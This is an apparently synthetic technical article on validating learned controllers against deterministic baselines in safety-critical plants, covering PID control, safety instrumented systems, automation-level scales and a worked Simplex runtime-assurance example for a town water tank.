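# Validating learned controllers against deterministic baselines in safety-critical systems

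## Learned controllers, deterministic controllers and the plants they run

Automatic controllers run most of the equipment in power stations, waterworks, chemical plants and nuclear plants. They read measurements such as temperature or water level and set valves, pumps and heaters accordingly. Traditionally, engineers have written the rules these controllers follow. A learned controller instead acquires its mapping from measurements to commands by fitting data or by trial and error. Before giving it some of the work, an operator must validate it by gathering evidence that it will do the job acceptably in that plant. Operators usually compare it with the deterministic baseline, the engineered logic that already runs the plant and to which the plant can return.

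### The control loop and a water tank

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of plant control. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller uses the measurement and a target value, the set point, to compute a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. Gamer and Isaksson, two engineers at the equipment maker ABB, give the example of a motor that runs too fast. The controller reduces the motor's current, the motor slows, the sensor registers the new speed, and the cycle repeats. The loop is closed because the measured result feeds back to the controller. In an open loop, the equipment runs on a fixed setting regardless of the result.

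In an invented example, a town's water tank has a cross-sectional area of 10 square metres, and its level must stay between 1.00 and 4.00 m. A pump delivers up to 0.05 cubic metres a second, and the town draws between zero and that amount. The level sensor is accurate to 2 cm. The controller computes a new command every 10 seconds. The pump takes 20 seconds to stop or to reach full speed, and its flow changes linearly during that time.

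The level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area. At worst that is 0.05 / 10, or 5 mm a second. At that rate the level moves 5 cm between commands and takes ten minutes to go from one limit to the other. A pump at full speed delivers another half a cubic metre while it is stopping, which raises the level by a further 5 cm if nobody is drawing water. When demand is at its maximum, the pump at full speed only matches it, so if the level is near the lower limit, a controller can hold it there but cannot raise it until the town uses less.

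The baseline for this tank is a PID loop, short for proportional, integral and derivative. With *e* for the error (set point minus measured level), the commanded flow is

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

where Kp, Ki and Kd are three numbers, the gains, that an engineer chooses. Take a set point of 2.50 m and a Kp of 0.1 cubic metres a second per metre of error. At a level of 2.30 m the proportional term asks for 0.02 cubic metres a second. If the town is drawing 0.03, that is too little, and with this term alone the level would settle at 2.20 m, where the error is just large enough to match the demand. The integral term removes the leftover error, because it keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swing past the set point.

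PID control still dominates this layer of industry. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) attributes this to its simple structure, easy implementation and robust performance over a wide range of conditions. Its weak point is tuning, because good gains are hard to find for a process that is complex or changes over time (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*).

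Model predictive control (MPC) is the main engineered alternative. At each step, the controller uses an explicit model of the process to predict what different series of commands would do over the coming minutes or hours. It picks the series that best meets its objective within the limits, sends only the first command, and repeats the calculation when the next measurement arrives. Given a forecast that demand will jump in five minutes, an MPC controller would fill the tank beforehand, which a PID loop cannot do. MPC requires more computation and modelling effort, and Bloor and colleagues list strongly nonlinear processes, on/off choices and uncertainty as difficult for it. An MPC controller with an engineer's model counts as a baseline. If a network fitted to data replaces that model, the commands depend on something that nobody wrote, and the controller has most of the difficulties of learned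 controllers.

Engineers place interlocks around the loops. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action regardless of what the loop commands. For example, an interlock might keep the pump from starting while the valve on its suction side is shut.

### The layers of a plant, and where learning sits

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where machine learning already appears.

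| Level | What sits there | In the waterworks | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump | Source of training data |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar units | The unit that runs the PID loop | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2, local supervisory | Operator screens and supervisory software for one process | The tank's screen in the control room | Early warning of equipment faults |
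| 3, site-wide supervisory | Archives of process data, production management | Records of every level and flow | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office systems | Billing and planning | Language models, workflow tools |

Nearly everything in the last column predicts or advises. A learned controller that sends commands to the pump goes much further, and CISA urges caution with such controllers because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

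Such a controller could replace the PID loop at level 1, or it could work above the loop and adjust its set point. The second arrangement follows existing practice, since control loops are often nested. NIST describes plants in which one loop supplies the set point for another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Bloor and colleagues built a version in which a learned controller sets an economic schedule and an MPC controller beneath it keeps the process within its constraints. With this arrangement, the baseline still controls the process, and the learned controller can cause harm only through the set points it outputs.

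### The safety instrumented system

A safety instrumented system is separate from all of these layers and has its own sensors, logic and final switches or valves. It is designed to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. For the water tank, a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump would be enough, provided it shares nothing with the level sensor or the PID unit. According to NIST, designers historically kept such systems physically and logically separate from ordinary control, though some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device.

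The governing standard in the process industries is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511. The first edition of Part 1 (IEC, 2003), since revised, requires any ordinary control system that does not meet the standard to be separate from and independent of the safety functions, so that a fault in the control system cannot compromise them.

Switching off the pump prevents the tank from overflowing, but the town continues to draw water, and at full demand the level falls from the upper limit to the lower one in ten minutes. IEC allows for processes of this kind, in which a safe state exists only under continuous control. Because of them, a plant with a learned controller usually needs a working backup controller as well as an off switch.

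The standard grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. It measures a function that must work continuously by its rate of dangerous failures per hour, and one that waits for an emergency by its average probability of failure when the emergency comes. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from a cross-industry safety group, describes this second type as the most common in the process industry.

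| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

IEC forbids designers to assume a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that does not meet the standard. They must therefore assume that an ordinary PID loop fails dangerously at least once every 11 years or so on average, however good its record.

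Every layer of protection behind the controller is designed using that assumption. If the float switch fails on one demand in a hundred and ordinary control calls on it once in 11 years, the tank overflows about once in 1,100 years. If a learned controller instead drives the level up to the switch once a year, the tank overflows about once in 100 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. IEC asks operators to compare the demand rate in service with the rate assumed in the design, and a change of controller is an obvious time to do this.

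SIL figures are also less certain than they look. Engineers calculate them from component failure data, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In a worked example from the 61508 Association, the calculated risk reduction factor for a pressure-protection function fell from 717 to 295 once the calculation allowed for yearly tests that miss some faults. For design errors, including software errors, IEC concedes that no such statistics are possible, because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict.

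### How a learned controller is made

The simplest method is imitation. Engineers record what an expert does, such as a human operator, a PID loop or an MPC controller. They then adjust a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the expert's commands. Imitating an MPC controller saves computing time, because the network replaces an optimisation at every step with one quick calculation. Bloor and colleagues cite a related approach for a crystallisation process, in which researchers inferred the operating policy from an expert MPC scheme. A weakness of imitation is that a good expert avoids bad situations, so the record contains few examples of how to handle them. For example, logs from a PID loop that holds the tank near 2.50 m contain almost nothing about what to do at 3.90 m.

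Reinforcement learning does without the expert. The programmer defines a state (for the tank: level, demand, pump speed), the possible commands, and a cost for each step, such as the electricity used plus a heavy penalty whenever the level leaves its range. The learning program tries commands, records the costs that follow, and shifts its policy, the mapping from state to command, towards whatever proved cheaper. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that minimises

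E[ Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ]

where xₜ is the state at step t, uₜ the command, φ the cost of the step and E the average over everything that chance might bring. Trial and error includes error, so training tends to start in a simulator. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage scheme for bioprocesses in which the policy first trains offline on an approximate model and then goes on training online, to adapt to the true behaviour of the plant.

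Safety limits are difficult to fit into this scheme. Bloor and colleagues require the state to be within its limits at each step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The tank's controller issues 8,640 commands a day, so with a δ of one in a thousand, the level could be out of range at about nine steps every day. If each such step counts as a failure, achieving a rate of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour would require a δ below 3 in 100 million. Many algorithms provide a weaker guarantee and satisfy the limits only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider inadequate for most engineering systems. They add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee a stable loop or one that settles exactly on its set point.

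Operators still want learned controllers because a loop that adapts can spare them repeated manual tuning. Learning from interaction can also replace a process model that would take months to build, and it can handle prices and demand that shift while the process is still responding. CISA advises operators to ask first whether an established tool would meet the need. Such a tool would probably be enough for one tank and one pump. Learning is easier to justify when many loops interact or the equipment changes as it ages.

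### What "deterministic" means

A learned controller can be deterministic too. Once training has ended and the engineers have frozen the weights, a neural network is a fixed formula that gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. Any other randomness is a design choice. Some reinforcement-learning policies draw their commands from a probability distribution, and the engineers who build large language models usually add randomness to the output, as CISA notes. A controller that keeps learning in service is different because its formula changes from week to week. The PID loop is deterministic given both the level and the memory in its integral term, so the same level can produce different commands on different days.

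The baseline has a specification that people can read and check over the whole input range, and the network does not. An engineer can see from the PID formula that one extra centimetre of error adds 0.001 cubic metres a second to the proportional term, whether the level is 1.20 m or 3.71 m. Interlocks are similarly readable. IEC describes programming languages, including ladder diagrams, that are designed so that people who work in the process industry can understand them. It also defines validation as a demonstration that the installed safety system meets its written safety requirements in all respects. For a network, engineers can write down the result they want, a level between 1.00 and 4.00 m, but the only complete description of how it computes each command is a table of weights that a reader cannot interpret.

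The size of this gap depends on the inputs. A network that received only the current level would be easy to inspect, because at steps of 2 cm there are 151 levels between the limits and the whole function fits on one graph. If it received the last ten levels instead, so that it could detect trends, there would be about 6 × 10²¹ combinations. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these, and without further analysis, good answers at two neighbouring test points do not guarantee a good answer at a point between them.

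Determinism also does not guarantee correct commands. A frozen network that gives a wrong command for some input will give it again whenever that input recurs, so repeating the same test adds no information. IEC calls this a systematic failure, meaning that it follows in a fixed way from a cause in the design and can be removed only by changing the design. The plant can change, too, while the network stays the same. CISA lists this drift among the main risks because a model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data.

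### Safe, and at least as good

Validation has to establish whether the learned controller is safe and whether it performs at least as well as the baseline. For the tank, safety means the level stays between 1.00 and 4.00 m under every pattern of demand the town can produce. Performance includes electricity used per cubic metre, pump wear and how steady the level stays.

A learned controller can do well on one measure and fail on another. A network that cuts the electricity bill by a tenth but floods the street once a year is better than the baseline on an average day, but it is unsafe. Another might never approach a limit yet start and stop the pump so often that the motor burns out in months. A comparison with the baseline also cannot replace a safety case, because the baseline may have avoided failure by luck. If demand has never jumped from zero to full while the tank was low, the PID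 loop's failure-free record is little evidence of how it would handle that event.

Operators can also use different tools for safety and performance. They can secure safety from outside the network, with the float switch or with runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor hands control to a backup controller before the water level can break a limit. They have to measure performance on the network itself, perhaps at first in shadow mode, where it computes commands that never reach the pump. How much evidence they need depends on the level of automation, since a person who approves each command may catch some errors. CISA recommends setting thresholds for both safety and performance during operation, so that the plant reverts to conventional control when the AI system falls short on either. The performance threshold is much easier to monitor, because a wasteful controller shows up in the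 first electricity bills, while an unsafe one can run for years before the town produces the demand pattern that exposes it.

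## Levels of automation, from manual to autonomous operation

Levels of automation form a scale that describes how the work of running a plant is divided between the machine and people. The four parts of this work are monitoring the process, deciding what to do, acting, and serving as the fallback, which means taking over when the normal arrangement fails. The level determines who can catch a learned controller's mistake.

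### The scales in use

The best-known scale, from the engineering society SAE, divides driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, but the driver must take back control on request. At level 4, the driver can stop paying attention in those circumstances, and level 5 covers all circumstances. In *The autonomous industrial plant* (2020), Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues proposed six levels for process plants based on this scale, from no autonomy to full autonomy.

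Wiese's *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, also written for ABB, matches the road levels to plant operation. Starting up a plant by hand is level 0, and a control loop that holds one variable at its set point is level 1. At level 2, operators watch from the control room and step in when an alarm sounds. A plant that produces continuously with only a handful of service staff is roughly at level 3. Plant engineers adopted the road scale's numbering, its emphasis on who must pay attention, and the idea that a level can apply only in some circumstances. The analogy is weakest at the fallback, because a car can often stop at the roadside, whereas a water tank keeps draining after its pump stops.

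ARC Advisory Group, a consulting firm for industrial technology, published its own scale of automation, from level 0 to level 5, in 2020. Level 0 has no automatic actions. At level 1 the equipment supplies information and people run the plant. Level 2 adds control loops such as PID. Level 3 adds logic for foreseeable exceptions, such as half-empty bottles that a labelling line pushes aside. At level 4 the system might detect that a pump is about to fail, switch to a standby pump and notify the staff, who still have to repair the first one. Level 5 needs no human intervention, and ARC's example is a mine with driverless haul trucks.

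NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, had begun earlier with NE 161, its 2016 recommendation on remote operation. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, reports that NE 161 suggested three levels. The public abstract in NAMUR's *NE 161 is newly published* (2016) gives the recommendation's aims but does not define the levels. Birk and Krauss (2015), of the chemical company BASF, had already described three stages in *Remote Operations in der Prozessautomatisierung*, based on talks at NAMUR's 2014 general assembly, though NE 161 may define its levels differently. At their first stage, a plant has a central control system that gradually incorporates all its instruments. At the second, the plant normally runs without routine interventions by operators. At the third, it is unstaffed at least outside normal working hours and is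 supported by a remote centre.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 sets out five "notional" levels that apply only to AI. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, AI provides insight in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out those recommendations. At level 3, it decides and operates under human oversight, and at level 4 it does so without oversight.

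*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025), presented at ESREL, a European conference on safety and reliability, sets out another five levels. Level 1 is manual control. At level 2 a person makes the decisions with the help of alarms, displays and trend analysis. At level 3 the person and the machine share control, and the person intervenes on defined triggers and can override the machine. At level 4 the machine controls the process under constant human supervision. At level 5 the machine makes all the decisions, and people handle matters such as maintenance.

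Few of these scales name all four tasks at every level, so some entries in the table are inferences from the descriptions.

| Scale | Who monitors | Who decides | Who acts | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASF, stages 1–3 (published a year before NE 161) | People with the control system; from a distance at 3 | Machine for routine work from 2 | Machine for routine work from 2 | People at every stage; from a distance at 3 |
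| ARC, levels 0–5 | People at 0; machine supplies data from 1 | People at 0 and 1; machine for loops at 2, foreseen exceptions at 3, some failures at 4, everything at 5 | People at 0 and 1; machine from 2 | People up to 4; no person at 5 |
| ABB, levels 0–5 (Wiese's version) | People up to 2; machine in some circumstances from 3 | People direct the loops up to 2; machine in some circumstances from 3 | Machine for single loops from 1 | People up to 3; no person at 4 in some circumstances, or at 5 in any |
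| NRC, levels 0–4 | People up to 3; machine at 4 | People up to 2; machine from 3 | People up to 2; machine from 3 | People up to 3; no person at 4 |
| Small modular reactors, levels 1–5 | People at 1; people with machine support at 2; both at 3 and 4; machine at 5 | People at 1 and 2; shared at 3; machine from 4 | People at 1 and 2; shared at 3; machine from 4 | People up to 4; no person at 5 |

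Levels on one scale cannot be converted directly to levels on another. The water tank with its PID loop and an operator who steps in when an alarm sounds is level 2 for ARC and Wiese and probably level 3 for Mascherona and colleagues, but level 0 for NRC because it involves no AI. If a learned controller replaces the PID loop and the operator's duties stay the same, the tank moves to level 3 on NRC's scale but may stay at the same level on the others.

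The jump follows from the way NRC separates automation from autonomy. An automated system acts on predefined rules, as a reactor protection system does when a measurement passes a fixed limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) similarly classes a thermostat as automated but not autonomous, because its explicit controller pursues a fixed set of goals. NRC is not entirely consistent, though. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023), a set of workshop slides for the agency, defines autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A frozen network that only holds the water level would hardly qualify under that definition. The definition in the strategic plan is more useful for validation because it identifies the controllers whose rules nobody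 wrote down.

### One plant, several levels

ARC notes that different units of a plant are likely to be at different levels. A level belongs to one function under stated conditions, so even a single level per unit is too coarse. Litjens (2024), in *End User View on Autonomous Operations*, associates level 3 with routine daily to weekly tasks and level 4 with weekly to monthly ones. In Wiese's account, the same plant is at level 0 during start-up and level 2 in normal running.

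In the waterworks, the PID loop holds the water level automatically, but an operator might restart the pump by hand after a power cut. The float switch near the rim cuts the power without operator approval. It is one of the simplest devices in the plant, but also among the most independent if we consider only who acts.

National Highways' *Autonomy Capability Levels*, a British scheme for construction machines, avoids a single number by scoring five factors separately: observing, understanding, deciding, acting and responsibility. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses an IEC definition, in which the degree of automation is the share of a system's functions that run automatically. This share is easy to calculate but gives every function equal weight. If three of a waterworks' five functions are automatic, its degree of automation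 is 60%. Adding an automatic monthly report as a sixth function raises it to 67% without changing anyone's role in an overflow.

### The tank at five levels

The hypothetical water tank shows what has to change as people hand more of the work to automation. Its level must stay between 1.00 and 4.00 m and can change by up to 5 mm per second.

In **alarm-only** operation, an operator sets the pump by hand, and the machine sounds an alarm when the level drifts too far. If the operator needs three minutes to respond, the level can move 90 cm in that time. The pump's slow response adds 5 cm and the sensor's error 2 cm, so the alarms must sound at 3.03 m on the way up and 1.97 m on the way down. A slower operator needs alarm points that are closer together, and they meet at 2.50 m when the response takes 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Beyond that, no level gives enough warning in both directions. An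 operator must always be on duty near the controls and is responsible for every command.

**Advice.** The learned controller now recommends a pump flow, and the operator decides whether to set it. The controller needs more instruments than the alarm did, such as a meter for the town's demand and a sensor for the pump's speed. An operator can't enter 8,640 commands a day by hand, so the controller has to give advice less often. One recommendation every 15 minutes makes 96 a day, but the water level can cross its whole range in ten minutes. The alarms and the operator have to stay, and the operator remains responsible.

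**Automatic with approval.** The operator approves the learned controller's proposal by pressing a button, and the machine carries it out. This needs a connection from the controller to the pump and an expiry time for each proposal. If a proposal waits two minutes, the level may have moved 60 cm since the controller calculated it. The simplest rule for unanswered proposals leaves the PID loop in control, so the baseline becomes the fallback when the operator is absent or busy. Responsibility starts to divide here, because the operator can only judge what the screen shows and somebody else designed the screen. This arrangement has no obvious place on NRC's scale, where a person carries out the recommendation at level 2 and the algorithm makes the decision at level 3.

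In **automatic operation under supervision**, the learned controller sends a command every 10 seconds while the operator watches. Nobody checks a command before it reaches the pump, so engineers must define the triggers for a takeover in advance, such as a level outside the alarm points or a missed command. A second level sensor is necessary because a fault in the first could give the controller a wrong reading and also prevent the takeover from triggering. If the PID loop takes over, its integral term must start from the current pump flow, or the flow will jump at the transfer. For the equivalent level of reactor automation, Mascherona and colleagues also require the machine to summarise its actions and raise an alert when it needs help.

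One operator can now supervise several tanks, and how many depends on how often each tank raises an alarm. Birk and Krauss cite an IEC guideline that allows an average of six alarms per operator per hour. An operator with two plants can therefore accept an average of three alarms an hour from each, while an operator with twelve tanks can accept one every two hours from each.

**Unattended.** Once the nearest person is more than about five minutes away, nobody can serve as the fallback for this tank. A backup controller has to take over automatically, using instruments that do not depend on the learned controller. Other instruments have to replace the operator's walk around the plant. Birk and Krauss suggest cameras, thermal imaging and sound sensors, which could detect leaks, overheating or cavitation (the formation of damaging vapour bubbles in a pump). Repair staff still have to come, but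 they can wait until morning. Since no operator has made a decision, responsibility shifts to the people who set the operating envelope and released the controller for use.

Changing the plant can be as effective as changing the controller. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* argues that higher autonomy calls for rethinking the physical plant along with its control and safety systems. Doubling a tank's area, for example, would halve the speed at which its level rises and falls, so the longest acceptable response time would increase from under five minutes to almost ten.

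A plant can run unattended without a learned controller. Birk and Krauss describe a BASF antioxidant plant in Kaisten, Switzerland, whose control system dates from 1994. The plant runs with a single operator and is empty at night and at weekends. Critical alarms go to a staffed plant next door, and the day shift corrects slow drifts. Birk and Krauss credit a deep understanding of the process and consistent maintenance, and say that getting there took a great deal of work.

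### Conditions for moving up

Most of the scales describe the levels but don't specify what an operator must show before moving to the next one. ARC lists considerations such as personnel, available technology and how critical the process is, but sets no threshold. Birk and Krauss set an economic condition, that each step must pay for itself.

The most detailed account of the steps comes from NAMUR and WIB, a process automation users' association based in The Hague. Litjens and colleagues describe the two associations' joint matrix, which redefines ARC's levels 3 to 5 and lists what a plant needs for each transition. In their example, a chemical company at level 2 reaches level 3 by adding model predictive control and feedforward control, which responds to a measured disturbance before it affects the process. It reaches level 4 when the system can recognise whether the plant is starting up,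 running or shutting down and respond to each. For level 5 it adds control loops that adapt to changing conditions and strategies for failed instruments, such as switching to backup sensors. The example lists functions to install but includes no test of whether they work safely. Adaptive loops would also make validation harder, because they may no longer behave as they did when engineers tested them.

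Mascherona and colleagues, who come closest to stating a safety condition, argue that a reactor should move to shared or supervisory control only if the risk in the takeover between person and machine is acceptable. To show that it is, designers identify the possible causes of a failed takeover, apply established good practice to them, and add safety margins for causes they may have missed. If necessary, they also calculate the probability of failure and compare it with the regulator's numerical targets. UK law requires designers to reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

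This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The paper assumes that AI is suitable for the task in principle, and a controller that hands over perfectly could still control the reactor badly. Meeting the condition also would not justify level 5, because Mascherona and colleagues rule out fully autonomous operation for nuclear plants.

### The nuclear regulator's position

The NRC has not set specific requirements for its levels. According to the strategic plan, higher levels rely less on human intervention and may therefore require greater regulatory scrutiny. The plan belongs to a series of publications that are not legally binding.

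Dennis lists autonomy as one of eight characteristics that could affect an NRC review. The others include the safety significance of the application, how well people can explain the system's output, and whether the model is frozen or continues to update. In September 2024, the NRC published a joint principles paper with Canada and the United Kingdom. According to NRC slides, the paper categorises AI by the significance of a failure as well as by autonomy.

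Existing guidance often assumes that people are present. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that a review for the agency found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. One category of gaps is "implied manual actions", and another concerns guides on keeping control rooms habitable, with clean air and low radiation. Nuclear Engineering International explains that if nobody works in the control room, such guidance could shift towards protecting the equipment.

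The working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps and ranked new rulemaking among the least desirable. It recommended a phased approach of developing guidance within each subject area for that area's uses of AI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page that uses the US government's new term for AI, mentions a September 2026 workshop about progress on the regulatory and technical questions.

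### Where plants stand

Estimates of how far industry has automated are rough, and several come from companies that sell automation or advice about it. ARC calls its level 1 common today, at least in parts of many operations. Wiese puts plant operation between levels 2 and 3 of ABB's version and considers level 4 still far off in most industries. Neither page is dated or gives a count of plants. The two estimates are closer than they look, since ARC puts a control loop at level 2 and Wiese puts it at level 1.

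ABB's outlook has become more optimistic. Wiese considered self-driving cars far ahead of industrial automation. Five years after ABB made its first proposal in 2018, Isaksson and Gamer look back in *Autonomous systems* and think some industrial uses could reach level 4 or 5 on a wide scale before cars do, because plants are fenced off and their staff have safety training. One of their examples is a Norwegian gas field where an automated start-up saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to ten hours. ABB achieved this mainly by automating what its engineers and the customer's engineers already knew, so it is evidence of progress in engineered logic.

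In the most recent estimate for nuclear plants, Mascherona and colleagues (2025) write that automation mainly supports decisions, for example by looking for anomalies and managing alarms, and that shared control of hazardous processes is "yet to be seen". *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors* (Ramuhalli and Cetiner, 2019) had described the state of the art as feedback systems that match power output to demand and automate reactor and feedwater control, with people handling anything abnormal. That already sounds like shared control, but the two accounts are consistent if the 2025 paper means control by more advanced automation, including AI, and excludes conventional control loops.

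Evidence from neighbouring fields also suggests that AI mostly advises. The Finnish trade outlet ETN reports on a market survey by the IT company Advania, whose head of networks knew of no industrial network in Finland where AI makes changes without human approval. He expects operators to begin with tasks whose effects they can contain and to loosen the limits as things go well. He also wants the AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it. The survey covers data network management, where an operator can often restore the old settings, which is easier than recovering water released from a tank.

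### What a level leaves out

Levels are useful as a shared language. Litjens wants plant owners to use the matrix in talks with suppliers so that both sides know which functions the owner wants. A supplier who offers an "autonomous" pump controller could mean anything from on-screen advice to a station that runs unstaffed all weekend. Specifying the level, along with the function and conditions it applies to, narrows this down. Dennis likewise calls a common understanding of the levels key to regulatory readiness.

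However, a common language would need fewer scales, and *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) has added another, with five levels for AI agents in manufacturing that run from assistance with tools to "self-evolution". These levels measure the complexity an agent can handle as well as its independence, so they cannot be compared with those of the older scales. The NAMUR and WIB matrix also includes reliability, since a plant at level 5 has no unexpected stops due to equipment breakdown. Strictly speaking, a plant would drop out of level 5 if a failed bearing stopped it unexpectedly, even if the division of work between people and machines had not changed.

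The more serious objection is that the division of labour does not show whether the arrangement is safe. A learned controller for a park fountain and one for a reactor's coolant pump would share a level on most of these scales if both ran unattended. So would a well-tested controller and a carelessly made copy of it in the same plant.

The level of automation still matters for safety. Ramuhalli and Cetiner point out that machine errors become more likely and more serious as autonomy increases, while people can have less opportunity to intervene. They treat the degree of autonomy as a design decision to be weighed against staffing, flexibility and complexity.

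Changing the level of automation alone can make the tank overflow ten times as often. Suppose the learned controller makes ten errors a year that would each overfill the tank if nothing stopped them, and there is no backup controller. In advisory mode, an operator catches nine of the ten errors, and a float switch fails once in a hundred demands, so the tank overflows about once in 100 years. Unattended, with the same controller and switch, it overflows about once in ten years. The calculation also needs the controller's error rate and the operator's success rate, and operators have to measure both because a scale of automation levels doesn't provide them.

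## Proofs of safety for a learned controller with a deterministic backup

A person who approves a learned controller's commands can catch some of its mistakes, but at one command every 10 seconds only a machine can check them. Runtime assurance gives this job to a trusted monitor. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, partly to upgrade control software while a system kept running. Simplex suits neural networks because engineers can prove that the plant stays within its limits without proving anything about the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses a Simplex layer to enforce safety in its plan for vehicles and robots that incorporate large pre-trained models.

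The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that its assumptions hold in a particular plant takes much longer.

### How the Simplex architecture works

Simplex consists of a learned controller, a backup controller and a decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch. The learned controller normally runs the plant and does not need to be verified. The backup must keep the plant safe and be simple enough to analyse, but it may waste electricity. In every control period, the learned controller proposes a command, and the decision module computes which states the plant could reach by the end of the period under that command. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from all of those states, the decision module passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

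A plant can be within its limits but already unable to stay there, so checking the limits alone would not be enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but can no longer stop in time. Similarly, when the water tank's level is 3.99 m and the pump is at full speed, the level is still below the 4.00 m limit, but the pump can add another 5 cm while it is stopping.

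Engineers therefore work with a smaller set of states, the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calculates this region for a rover whose backup brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is recoverable if every obstacle is farther away than that.

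The tank has a similar formula. After a stop command, the pump's flow q falls by 0.0025 cubic metres a second every second. The pump delivers another 200q² cubic metres before it stops, which raises the level by 20q² metres if nobody is drawing water. A state with level L is therefore recoverable at the upper limit if

L + 20q² ≤ 4.00

At full flow (0.05 cubic metres a second) the level may be at most 3.95 m, and at half flow almost 3.99 m.

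The region depends on the backup, so engineers have to check that the backup meets the formula's assumptions. The tank's PID loop has a set point of 2.50 m and a proportional gain of 0.1. At 3.88 m, the proportional term gives a flow of −0.138, so the pump should be off. A large enough integral term could cancel this and keep the pump running, so engineers have to limit it. If they keep it between zero and 0.05 and leave out the derivative term, the loop turns the pump off above 3.00 m and runs it at full speed below 2.00 m. They can confirm this on paper from the PID formula, so the baseline can serve as the backup.

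### Why safety does not depend on the learned controller

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the switching condition formally. Let x be the state of the plant, u the proposed command, η the length of a control period, U the set of unsafe states and R the recoverable region. The decision module must switch to the backup if

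Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅  or  Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

The module must switch to the backup if the learned controller's command could lead to an unsafe state during the period, or to an unrecoverable state at the end of it. The check must cover every disturbance the designers allow for, which in the tank means any demand between zero and 0.05 cubic metres a second. If the sensor is imprecise, the module must run the check for every state that fits the reading.

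The proof is by induction. Suppose the plant is in R at the start of a period. If the decision module passes the learned controller's command, the switching condition was false, so the plant stays safe during the period and is in R at the end. If the module sends the backup's command, the plant also stays safe and ends in R, by the definition of R. In both cases the next period starts in R, so a plant that starts in R never becomes unsafe.

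This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose u, so it holds whether the commands come from a well-trained network, a random number generator or an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also change the controller without repeating the verification. This solves the safety half of the problem with controllers that keep learning in service, but performance measurements from before a change may no longer apply after it.

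### The tank's switching levels

The simplest monitor for the tank ignores the proposed command and assumes the worst possible one. If the level sensor reads r, the true level may be 0.02 m higher. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge for another 10 seconds, the level can rise by 0.05 m before the next check. If the backup then stops the pump, the level can rise by a further 0.05 m. The monitor can therefore accept a reading only if

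r + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 ≤ 4.00

so it must switch at 3.88 m.

At the lower limit, the true level may be 0.02 m below the reading. With the pump off and the town drawing as much as it can, the level falls by 0.05 m in one period. It falls by another 0.05 m during the 20 seconds the pump needs to reach full speed. The monitor must therefore switch at a reading of 1.12 m. In the worst case, the level comes to rest at 1.00 m and stays there until demand drops.

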